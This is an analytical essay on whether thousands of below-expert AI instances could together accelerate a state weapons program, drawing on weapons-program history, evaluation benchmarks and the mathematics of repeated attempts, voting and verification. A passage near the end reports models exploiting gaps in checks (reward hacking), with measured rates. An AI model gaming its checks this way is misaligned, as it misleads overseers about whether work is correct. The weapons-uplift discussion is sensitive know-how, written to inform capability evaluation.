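# Whether many AI instances below expert level could together speed up a weapons program

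## The argument and its premises

A state weapons program is a government organisation that develops and produces a weapon. It has scientists and engineers, supported by technicians, programmers, analysts and administrators, as well as laboratories, production facilities and a budget that runs for years. AI developers worry that their models could help such programs. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer has said stronger safeguards are needed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added one for substantial help to "moderately resourced state programs" in March 2025, according to the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

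One common way to check a model for dangerous abilities is the single-instance test, in which testers give one running copy a question or a bounded task and score the result, often against a human expert. A score below the expert's looks reassuring. But a weapons program could run thousands of copies, and even if each were weaker than the expert, together they might do enough literature review, calculation, coding and troubleshooting to finish the weapon substantially sooner. A single-instance test would not measure this combined effect.

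### Instances, uplift and acceleration

An AI model is a large file of numbers set during training, and an instance is one running copy of the model working on one task. Anyone with the file and enough computers can run many instances at once and give each a different job. A weapons program that needs a second metallurgist has to find one, whereas a second instance requires only more computing time. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), an economic model of firms that employ both people and AI, treats this as a basic difference between the two, with human expertise in fixed supply and AI expertise reproducible.

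Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) estimated that OpenAI could deploy 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, counting only tasks that its models could already do. The estimate combined two methods. The first started from the roughly 19 trillion tokens (word fragments) that OpenAI's models probably produced each day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, which implies 80 million workers. But a model and a person may need different numbers of tokens for the same work, so the second method used the number of tokens that GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, needed for software tasks that take a person an hour. It gave 2.4 to 24 million workers.

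A weapons program would have far less hardware than OpenAI, but it would also need far fewer workers. Epoch estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour's worth of human debugging for $1 to $10. At that price, the work of a thousand full-time workers for a year, at 2,000 hours each, would cost $2 million to $20 million. The price has probably dropped since then, because Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

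Uplift is what an actor can achieve with AI beyond what the same actor could achieve without it, so an answer that greatly helps an amateur can be worthless to a national laboratory. Aggregate uplift is the uplift a whole program gets from all the AI work done for it, rather than from one answer or session. Program acceleration is a narrower measure of how much less calendar time the program needs to reach a given result. If a program would take ten years without AI and takes eight with it, the acceleration is two years. If AI instances take over all the program's report-writing but the weapon still arrives in year ten, the program has had aggregate uplift, perhaps in the form of a smaller payroll, but no acceleration.

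*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) gives a reason to treat states separately from other actors. States may get less relative uplift because they start from a high baseline, but a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when combined with specialist staff, proprietary data and advanced infrastructure. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it suggests that AI could still help a program whose experts are better than the AI.

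### The five premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Much of a weapons program's work is ordinary technical labour, such as reading, calculating, programming and finding faults.
2. Sub-expert instances (instances that perform worse than a leading human specialist on the task in question) do such work acceptably, and a program can run them by the thousand.
3. The program can check what the instances produce and combine it into something usable.
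4. The work this saves lies where it shortens the program.
5. Single-instance tests do not measure the sum of all this work.

*Conclusion:* a below-expert score on a single-instance test does not rule out substantial program acceleration.

The list is a reconstruction. It joins claims that different people have made separately, mostly without weapons in mind.

The most familiar similar idea is the "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the vision behind the phrase in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and returned to it in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he describes millions of instances of one model, each absorbing information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes them as machines with Nobel-level ability across many fields. Testing a single instance would reveal that ability,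 because the instance would outperform the expert. The weapons argument concerns an earlier stage, when each instance is still below expert level and the same test shows nothing alarming.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) come closer on this point in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They ask developers to take seriously the possibility that artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any task people routinely do, will first appear in a group of less capable agents rather than in one model. In their example, one agent assigns the work for a financial report, a second searches for news and filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth analyses the trend. Together they produce something that none of them could produce alone. The researchers propose watching for tasks that groups of agents routinely solve but single agents cannot.

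The weapons argument assumes less than the account by Tomašev and colleagues. Their account requires the group to gain a new ability, which takes agents with different skills. The weapons argument requires only many instances and a program with a lot of code to check. A thousand instances can check a thousand pieces of code without the group having any ability that a single instance lacks.

### Which premises are empirical

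The premise about ordinary labour is a claim about history and about how organisations spend their hours. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) describes the Manhattan Project, the American effort that built the first atomic bombs, as a small team of thinkers directing a massive "execution apparatus". This description fits the argument well. To calculate how fast science could go, the paper also assumes that roughly 90% of scientific labour is routine, a figure not based on any measurement of working hours.

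Whether sub-expert instances do such work acceptably is also an empirical question, and what counts as acceptable depends on how the output is used. A literature summary with two errors may be fine if a chemist reads it critically the same afternoon, but harmful if forty other instances build on it overnight.

This leads into checking and combining. Everything here depends on having a verifier, which is any means of telling a right output from a wrong one: a proof checker, a simulation, a physical test, a human reviewer. Combining has a difficulty of its own, which a toy example from Imas and colleagues brings out. A coder has skill 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the reverse. The competence $L$ of a team is the harmonic mean of its average skills,

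$$L = \frac{2}{1/\bar{y}_1 + 1/\bar{y}_2},$$

which punishes the team for whatever it does worst. Alone, the coder and the writer each score 1.8. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 at each skill and scores 5. Now put a thousand copies of the coder into the same formula. They still average 9 and 1, and they still score 1.8. Copies of one model share their weak spots, so more copies mean more output with the same hole in it. In a weapons program the existing staff might fill the hole, which is one more reason to judge the program and the AI together.

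The premise that the saved work shortens the program is also empirical, and it is easy to overlook. A project's critical path is the chain of dependent steps that sets the shortest time it can take. Saving labour on steps outside that path saves money but doesn't make the project finish sooner. Amodei allows that the response time of the physical world may limit even AI copies far more able than the ones at issue here.

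The premise about tests is mostly conceptual. The instances' combined work depends on how many there are and how the program checks and organises them. A test of one instance varies none of these, so its score does not measure the combined work. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) makes the same distinction for a different use of AI. It separates the model, the agent (the model with its memory and tools) and the deployed system of agents, operators and organisation, and warns that some behaviour appears only in the deployed system. In the toy economy of Imas and colleagues, "coordinators" have skill 1 at both coding and writing and come last on any test taken alone, but adding two of them to twelve specialists raises total output from 165.3 to 182.0.

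Even if tests of single instances don't measure what a group can do, whether they predict it is still an empirical question. If higher single-instance scores reliably went with more useful swarms, developers could use those scores to estimate how useful a swarm would be. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026), a theoretical study of groups of agents, gives a reason to doubt this, because an operator can improve what a group does by improving only the coordination, and tests of each agent will not detect the change. But the study also suggests that crude agents can sustain "a coder and a reviewer, not an organization". If that is right, weak scores are some evidence about what the collective can do.

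### How strong the conclusion is

The conclusion is about what a test score can rule out, so it could be true even if AI had not sped up any weapons program. Showing that AI is accelerating a weapons program would take evidence that a particular program has access to the AI, uses it, and meets the first four premises.

The conclusion is worth debating if it means that a developer should draw little comfort from a below-expert score. Read very literally, it is trivial, since hardly any single test score rules anything out. The more substantial claim depends on how likely the first four premises are to all be true, because a program with excellent AI labour but no verifier would get a pile of unusable output. Someone who gave each premise a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would give all four together a 24% chance, which might still be high enough to act on when the risk is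 a weapon. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the general point about arguments of this kind that evidence for one step "does not automatically support the entire pathway".

### What "sub-expert" means in late 2026

Whether a current model is sub-expert depends on the task. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and has helped to solve problems that had long been open, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Yet it completes only 20.8% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard.

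*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 real commissions, including architecture, product design, game development, data analysis and video. Each comes with the client's brief, the input files and the finished work of a paid professional, who took 28.9 hours on average. Three human evaluators compare the AI's version of each project with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of projects. Many failures were basic, with 35.7% of the AI deliverables incomplete and 17.6% involving corrupted files.

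The figure then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and by November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Part of the rise came from the setup around the models, even though the test consisted of individual projects. For the 15.8% result, the Center gave each model up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the first agent's work until it improved. The Center found the critic especially useful, though it did not separate that gain from the rest.

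The Center found that models were no less successful on projects that took people longer. Models could not transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they finished some coding jobs in minutes that would take a person hours. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, call this unevenness "jagged". Models' performance on a weapons program's tasks would presumably be jagged too, with models better than the experts at some tasks, useful on others and unable to do the rest.

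Passing a project on the index means matching a competent freelancer, which is a lower bar than matching a leading specialist. A pass therefore fairly represents work that is acceptable but below expert level. The index also shows how a worker that fails more often than it succeeds can still save labour. A hundred average projects take professionals 2,890 hours. If an AI completes 41.3% of them regardless of length, it replaces about 1,190 of those hours. Evaluators in the original study took 11.4 minutes on average to judge a deliverable, so three of them judging all hundred would spend 57 hours in total.

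The calculation overstates the AI's usefulness, because the evaluators could compare its work with a professional's finished version. A weapons program that already had such a version would not need the AI. The program also can't simply have another model do the checking. An automated judge built by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, while human evaluators passed 6.25%.

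The index also leaves out physical labour, work that requires dealing with a client, and jobs done as part of a team. A weapons program involves a great deal of physical and team work, so the 41.3% figure does not apply to one. Determining how much of the program remains without that work requires historical evidence.

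## How much of a weapons program is ordinary technical work

In 1942 the physicist Robert Oppenheimer thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems of designing an atomic bomb. A colleague then planned a laboratory with room for 43 people, five of them secretaries. Within three years that laboratory, at Los Alamos in New Mexico, had a technical staff of about 3,000. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie explains the growth in a chapter of *Knowing Machines* (1996) written with Graham Spinardi. The physicists had expected producing the nuclear material to be the hard part, and they underestimated the practical engineering needed to turn it into a weapon. The engineering problems were so varied that only a large organisation could solve them.

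Later programs also underestimated how many people they would need. Britain's first plans for a post-war atomic research establishment, in 1944, allowed for fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952 the British program employed more than 5,000 people, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on the weapon itself. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, had to justify asking for 70 people, and he ended up needing many times that number.

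Most of these people were not weapons experts, since hardly any existed. Los Alamos gave new recruits narrow tasks, and some recruits brought skills from unrelated fields. The laboratory hired an entomologist and several other biologists because they knew how to handle very small samples. This fits the premise that much of a weapons program is ordinary technical labour.

Much of the ordinary labour in a weapons program is physical. The workforce that built the reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, peaked at 45,000, fifteen times the technical staff of Los Alamos. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists part of what a state needs for a nuclear weapon: nuclear material, physicists, chemists, computing power, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, institutions that can manage a large construction project, and a test site. AI instances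 could do some of the specialists' work and help the managers with paperwork, but they couldn't supply the material, the plants or the site. They could therefore do a much larger share of the work in a weapons laboratory than in a whole program, where desk work probably takes up a small share of the hours.

### Calculation and code

Los Alamos organised some of its calculations much as a weapons program would organise AI instances under this argument. One mathematical model required so much arithmetic that a group of women, mostly wives of the scientists, spent weeks on it with hand-operated calculators. Each woman did one operation, such as adding, multiplying or cubing, and did not need to understand the physics. The group could rearrange itself for the next problem. MacKenzie compares it to an assembly line. IBM punched-card machines arrived in April 1944 and helped greatly, though the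 staff did not entirely trust the results.

The specialists' work was harder to divide up. Their early attempts were too formal and mathematical, and most of the physical intuition reportedly came from one visitor, Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert on the motion of fluids. The laboratory's experiments gave less reassuring results than the model had. Hiring more women to do arithmetic would not have revealed the discrepancy, because they only calculated what the model predicted.

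Computers have long done the arithmetic. AI instances would also set up problems, choose methods and check answers. Models are now very good at mathematics, performing at expert level or above on the kinds of problems used in some tests. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and GPT-6 Astra's FrontierMath score is a much stronger result.

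However, a weapons calculation, unlike an Olympiad problem, does not come with everything needed to solve it. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. One designer told them that it was impossible even to write down all the relevant equations. Others said that choosing approximations took experience. A model that solves any well-posed problem could still be below expert level at deciding which problem to solve.

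The laboratories put their approximations into large computer programs that simulate how a weapon behaves. By the 1990s one of these programs typically had 100,000 to 1,000,000 lines, and designers had many to choose from. Writing code on that scale, testing it, finding its faults and moving it to new machines takes a lot of routine labour. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. The Center for AI Safety's later results on coding jobs suggest that the half-hour figure is already too low.

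The argument that many AI instances could together speed up a weapons program applies better to programming than to most of the other work, because maintaining a million lines of code involves thousands of small jobs. The American laboratories would not use a new code until it correctly predicted the results of earlier nuclear tests. A state that has never tested a weapon has no such results, so its AI instances could write a simulation that runs without errors but gives wrong answers without anyone noticing.

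### Literature review and the Nth Country Experiment

Reading what others have published helps a program avoid repeating their work and can help managers decide which approaches to drop. The Soviet team had the official American history of the bomb project, published in 1945, and a detailed description of the weapon from the spy Klaus Fuchs. The team still had to redo the calculations and experiments, but it was confident enough to pursue fewer approaches in parallel than the Americans had.

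The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a test of the concepts behind hazardous work, gives a rough indication of how well models know a technical literature. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1 scored around 87%, against 60% for human experts. This is weaker evidence than the results for mathematics and code, because the test measures what a model absorbed in training, whereas a literature review requires finding the right papers, noticing where they conflict and deciding which to believe. A model could score very well on the test and still confidently summarize a bad paper for a program.

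In the 1960s Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, ran the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a country without access to secrets could design a credible nuclear weapon. It gave the problem to recent physics PhDs with no weapons experience. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began in the spring of 1964. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The physicists used only open sources, though they could run calculations on Livermore's computers and ask for unclassified technical help. The National Security Archive (2025) describes the experiment and has published the declassified records.

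A committee followed their progress and communicated with them only in writing, because a facial expression might have told them that they had guessed right. Livermore had planned for one year, but the work took nearly three, much of it part-time, and added up to about three person-years. Dobson and Selden finished a draft report in December 1966. Nobody built the design, but it had a "hypothetical test" the following April. After their final briefing at Livermore, James Frank, an experienced weapons designer there, told them that it would have exploded with a force comparable to that of the Hiroshima bomb.

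Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, describes the experiment's result as an official finding that essentially no secrets were left in nuclear weapon design. Three people with a library and a computer replaced a team of specialists, which supports the weapons argument. The experiment is also an early case of expert substitution, in which another resource (in the argument, AI) is used for work that would otherwise require recruiting a scarce specialist.

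But Livermore selected its postdoctoral researchers strictly, and the three participants were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested that they couldn't. A better analogy for the participants would be a model that is expert in general physics but has never worked on weapons.

The paper design also left out most of the program. The participants assumed that their imaginary country had laboratories, factories and workshops. According to an appendix to their report, the plant for making the nuclear material would cost about $60 million, plus around $10 million a year to run, and would need several hundred staff. If three person-years are enough for a credible design, an AI that did all the design work would save only a tiny part of the labour. The participants also didn't have to manufacture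 anything, so they never had to find out why a part had come out wrong.

### Troubleshooting

In the late 1980s, when an American weapons plant found a nick or scratch on a component, it could send a report to the laboratory that had designed the weapon, where a designer would decide whether the defect mattered. Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 such reports a month for each weapon system. Many AI instances could sort through reports like these if plant staff described the defects well enough. Deciding which defects are harmless is harder, which is why the plants asked designers.

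The Virology Capabilities Test measures the ability to troubleshoot practical problems in virology laboratories. The Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed it with 57 expert virologists. The original version had 322 multiple-choice questions, many of them with images. Many questions came from problems the experts had met in their own experiments, and the developers tried to make the answers hard to find with a search engine. To get a human score for comparison, the developers tested experts on questions from their own specialities, excluding any they had helped to write or review.

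In April 2025, according to AI Frontiers, GPT-4o outperformed 53% of the experts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored at the 75th percentile, and OpenAI's o3 reached the 95th. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the same rise within the Claude family, from below the expert score to comfortably above it within a year.

These rankings do not show how often the models were right. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the experts' own accuracy as 21.1% on the questions that use only text. It counts 279 questions in the full test, of which 172 need images. When specialists get about one question in five right, a model can beat nearly all of them and still be wrong much of the time. Such a model may be useful to someone who can try several suggestions and discard the failures, but it may not be useful to someone who has only one chance.

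AI Frontiers also cites two tests of more general laboratory problems on which models were slightly below expert level at the time. On ProtocolQA, o3 scored 78% and the experts averaged 79%. On BioLP-bench, which is harder, OpenAI's smaller o4-mini scored 34% and the experts 38%. Gaps this small matter little if a program's staff can ask a model as many questions as they like at any hour. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a SecureBio researcher says that models have passed human experts on many biology tests in the past two years and that scores on many of the tests have little room left to rise.

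Fixing a real failure involves several things that a written test leaves out. In a test question, somebody has already noticed the failure and picked out the relevant facts, and a multiple-choice question also lists the right answer. In a laboratory, the person asking for help may have missed the important detail, or may not know that anything has failed until weeks later. Anthropic mentions visual cues that are hard to put into words, and steps that experienced people follow but never write down. Somebody also has to carry out the model's suggestion and see whether it works.

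A state program is better placed than an amateur to deal with these difficulties because its trained staff can describe a fault properly, recognise a foolish suggestion and try a sensible one. For such a program, a high score on the test is reasonable evidence that a model would be useful to consult, but much weaker evidence that it could replace the person doing the hands-on work.

### A large staff with uneven results

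If AI instances are like extra staff, it matters what weapons programs have achieved by adding staff. Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that ran much of the Soviet biological weapons program from the 1970s, employed thousands of people. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the success of such programs depends on intangible factors, such as how they organise and manage the work. Secrecy makes organising and managing the work harder because it restricts how knowledge spreads.

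*Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) reviews a book that draws on interviews with people who had worked in the Soviet and American biological weapons programs. According to the book, rigid central planning, shortages, political interference and secrecy hampered the Soviet program. Staff concentrated on following the correct procedure, and some faked their results. The program still produced very large quantities of biological agents, but it fell short of its aims despite vast resources.

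According to another review, by the Arms Control Association, she contrasts this with the American program before 1969, where scientists could share knowledge and had more room for creativity. Yet the American program also disappointed its sponsors. After almost three decades it could research, produce and test biological weapons, but had not made one that suited the military's needs. Poor coordination, repeated reorganisations and low political priority held it back.

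Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who took part in the roundtable, thinks the book makes the Soviet failure sound too complete. He asks how such a badly organised program could have achieved anything, and points to an accidental release from a Soviet facility in 1979 that might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing toward the town. A program can fail to make a reliable battlefield weapon and still make something extremely dangerous. Hymans also suggests that the Soviet program's size and fragmentation may have helped its scientists by making it harder for Moscow to interfere. Iraq's smaller program lacked this protection, and party loyalists replaced its professional scientists.

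Hymans's objection is a good one, but it doesn't show that more workers reliably produce better results. AI instances would have done little to solve some of Biopreparat's problems. If staff had given them faked results, their analyses would have been based on those results. They might have helped with other problems, for example by finding relevant work at one institute that another didn't know about. But managers would have had to let the instances read both institutes' files, and they kept the institutes apart for secrecy.

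### The dispute over tacit knowledge

MacKenzie and Spinardi's 1995 study makes the best-known objection to the idea that a weapons program can get what it needs from text, which is that the work also depends on tacit knowledge. This is skill that people learn through practice and personal contact and that is hard to pass on in writing. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi compare it to riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few can explain. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes their definition of explicit knowledge as information that people can put into words or symbols and therefore store and copy. Language models learn mainly from explicit knowledge. If building a weapon depends on skills that nobody has written down, adding more instances will not supply them.

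Part of the historical evidence comes from attempts to copy the American bomb. The Soviet team had Fuchs's description of it and Stalin's full support, and still took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, and took five years. Some of the delay came from having to build plants to produce nuclear material, but both programs also had to work out for themselves many practical steps that the Americans had already mastered.

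The interviews suggest that tacit knowledge mattered in established laboratories too. A new designer with a good background in physics took about five years to become useful. In the late 1980s the United States had only about fifty good designers by one estimate and seventy by another. One designer tried to put all his knowledge into a classified textbook and gave up. The designers had a reason to stress their own importance, since many opposed a ban on nuclear testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but note that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge.

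Iraq's nuclear program is the closest historical parallel to a state that gets most of its help from AI. The Iraqis had searched the open literature thoroughly. They had plenty of computing power, weapons-related software and much specialised equipment from Western companies. The program began in the mid-1970s and still had no weapon in 1991. An Israeli air raid made its main reactor unusable in 1981, which explains some of the delay. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute much of the rest to a lack of skilled people.

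They also qualify their claim. People in later programs know that the task is possible, which those in the first program did not. People can learn some of the necessary skills in civilian nuclear power or conventional weapons work. Nobody can rule out a simpler route to a crude weapon, because nearly all the known programs were meant to produce sophisticated arsenals. The line between tacit and explicit knowledge also moves as people write skills down or build them into machines.

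Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that AI does much to reduce the expertise needed to develop biological weapons. As George Mason University (2024) summarises her view, new tools bring new problems that take new expertise to solve. Brent and McKelvey (2025) disagree in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research organisation RAND. They argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier and so create a false sense of security.

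One paper examines the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who did complicated chemical work to make an explosive, along with past efforts to write down the steps of difficult virology. It uses these cases to identify what makes a technical project succeed, and argues that language models can explain this in words. It also tested three models from 2024 on a virology task and judged their guidance accurate. Anthropic's small laboratory pilot provides similar evidence, since even participants with only the internet did surprisingly well at basic biology tasks.

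Brent and McKelvey show that a determined person can sometimes do from written sources what experts assume requires an apprenticeship. An accurate answer from a model is weaker evidence of this, because it does not show that the person asking could carry out the advice. Brent and McKelvey's cases concern individuals or small groups trying to make something work once, while MacKenzie and Spinardi mostly studied large state programs that wanted to keep producing dependable weapons. Both sides could be right about the cases they chose.

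The weapons argument is about state programs, so MacKenzie and Spinardi's cases are the more relevant. They do not refute the argument, because a state program contains many well-documented tasks as well as a few that only experienced people can do. A state that already employs those people could give the documented tasks to AI instances and keep the rest for its own staff. A state without them would be in much the same position as Iraq, which had the literature, the software and most of the equipment, but too few people who knew how to use them.

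## When many weaker attempts can match one expert

A program that lacks a good specialist could have many AI instances each try to solve the specialist's problem, rather than dividing the work among them. This can work even if each instance usually fails, because only one needs to succeed.

### One success in many attempts

Suppose that each attempt solves the problem with probability $p$, and that the attempts are independent, so that one failure doesn't make another more likely. A single attempt fails with probability $1-p$. Two attempts both fail with probability $(1-p)^2$, and $k$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

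$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each instance has a $p = 0.05$ chance of solving a problem, the chance that 100 instances all fail is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, so at least one succeeds about 99.4% of the time. Thirty-two instances are enough to match a specialist who solves such problems 80% of the time.

This assumes that all the problems are equally hard for the model. If $p$ is instead 0.1 for half of them and zero for the other half, the average is still 0.05, so a test that allows one attempt per problem gives the same score on average. A hundred attempts per problem now solve nearly all of the easier half and none of the rest. The success rate can't exceed 50%, however many instances the program runs. Less extreme differences in difficulty also reduce the benefit of repetition, because extra attempts add little on problems that a few attempts would have solved.

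Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave language models up to 10,000 attempts at each of a set of mathematics and programming problems and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. Gemma-2B, a very small Google model, solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000, a more than 300-fold increase. If the problems had all been equally hard for it, 10,000 attempts would have solved about 86% of them. Pythia, an older family of models, solved none of the programming problems even after 10,000 attempts.

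A short run of failures doesn't show that $p$ is zero. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at a simulated network attack set by the UK's AI Security Institute. GPT-6 Astra then succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, although a setup error gave them more access than the institute had intended. If an instance's true success rate is 5%, a dozen attempts will all fail more than half the time. Nobody could tell from those twelve failures whether the problem needed fifty more attempts or a better model.

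### Why copies fail together

Copies of one model share weak spots because they had the same training. If the training data contained a wrong value for some property of a metal, every copy is liable to use it. Models pick their words partly at random, so the copies' answers differ, but this randomness adds no knowledge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Wu and colleagues, who found that the code a model writes is less varied than the code it was trained on. They also found that changing the prompt or the randomness setting didn't solve the problem.

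A program could use models from several companies instead. How much that would help depends partly on how often the models make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. In a larger set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

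Models from the same company agreed on more errors. But pairs of more accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. Some of this agreement may be harmless. A mistake in the answer key makes two correct models look as if they share an error, and some wrong options would tempt people too. Still, a program that buys several of the best models gets less variety than one might expect from the number of suppliers.

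Kim and colleagues also ran a hiring simulation that happens to test the repeated-attempts formula. Up to 20 firms each picked a language model at random, used it to rank the same applicants for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms' choices had been independent, each applicant would have had a 25% chance at each firm and, by the formula, a 99.7% chance of at least one interview across 20 firms. Around 20% of applicants got none. Many of them may have been weak candidates whom any sensible recruiter would reject. A hard technical problem is similar, because an obstacle that stops one AI instance is likely to stop the next.

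Attempts can be made less alike. Brown and colleagues kept every attempt separate and gave each the same prompt, but they expected better results if later attempts could see earlier ones, especially with feedback on what had gone wrong. The attempts would then depend on each other in a helpful way, but something would have to be able to supply the feedback.

### Voting

A program that can't check answers directly could let its instances vote. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in the eighteenth century when voting helps, and his result is known as the jury theorem. Take a question with two possible answers and three independent voters, each of whom is right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability $0.6^3$, or 21.6%. Exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4$, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, a little better than one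 voter. For an odd number $n$ of voters who are each right with probability $p$, the same reasoning gives

$$\sum_{j=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j}.$$

If 101 independent voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right about 98% of the time. If they are each right only 40% of the time, that falls to about 2%, because voting amplifies their tendency to be wrong. Both cases typically produce a vote of about 61 to 40, so the program can't tell from the result which one it is in.

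Shared errors can remove the benefit of voting. Suppose that 60% of questions suit the model, and each copy gets those right 90% of the time. The other 40% tend to mislead it, and each copy gets those right only 15% of the time. Each copy's average accuracy is then 60%. A vote among 101 copies is almost always right on the first group and almost always wrong on the second, so it is also right about 60% of the time.

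When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with well under half the votes if the wrong votes are scattered. Kim and colleagues' results show that wrong answers tend to cluster, which makes such a win less likely.

### What a verifier adds

The repeated-attempts formula gives the chance that at least one attempt is correct. With $p = 0.05$ and 100 attempts, about five answers will be correct, and the program still has to identify one of them. Brown and colleagues showed how much depends on this step.

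Some of the programming problems came from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of faults in real software. Each fault comes with automated tests that a correct repair should pass. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open Chinese model, repaired 15.9% of the faults with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time repaired 43% with one attempt each. Repeated attempts could also be cheaper. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model repaired 29.6% for $10.80, whereas one attempt each with the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired 26.7% for $51.

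For a set of mathematics word problems the researchers had no such tests. They used the known answers to measure coverage, which rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. They then tried to pick out the right answers without the answer key, by majority vote or with a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers. The best improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Voting failed because it chooses the most common answer, and correct answers to the hard problems were rare. Yet when the researchers read 105 of the correct solutions, over 90% of the reasoning was sound, which a better verifier could have used to help identify correct answers.

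All these models are now far out of date, and current ones would solve most of the problems on the first attempt. Systems that produce answers and judge them separately are older than language models. In *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) cite AlphaGo, the 2016 Go program, in which one network proposed moves and another scored the resulting positions. Because its proposals and judgements were good, AlphaGo needed to examine vastly fewer positions than the chess computer Deep Blue, which examined more than 100 million a second.

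Verifiers make mistakes, and those mistakes do more damage when the instances are weak. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct output and 1% of wrong ones. If 5% of outputs are correct, about 84% of the accepted ones are correct. If only 0.1% are correct, that share falls to about 9%. Running more instances increases the number of accepted outputs but doesn't change these proportions. A program with weaker instances therefore needs a stricter verifier.

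Software tests can give inconsistent or wrong results. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems could give different results when run twice on the same repair. In the competitive programming set, 35 of 122 problems had tests that rejected solutions listed as correct. Models also exploit gaps in a check instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the testing company Gray Swan measured reward hacking rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A weapons program using a model at the upper end of that range would need to inspect even the outputs that passed.

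Shared errors are also a problem when the verifier is another AI model. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted their wrong answers whenever it had made the same mistake. This may partly explain why the Center for AI Safety's automated judge passed nearly three times as many freelance projects as human evaluators did.

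Human reviewers may do better, but their time is scarce. If a reviewer needs $v$ hours to check an output and a fraction $p$ of outputs are good, finding a good one takes $v/p$ hours on average. Repetition saves expert time only if this is less than $w$, the time an expert would need to do the job. Judging a project on the Remote Labor Index took, on average, about 0.7% of the time a professional had needed to do it, so repetition would save time there whenever $p$ was above 0.7%. For work that takes a third as long to check as to do, $p$ would have to be above a third, and using an instance that usually fails might take more expert time than it saves.

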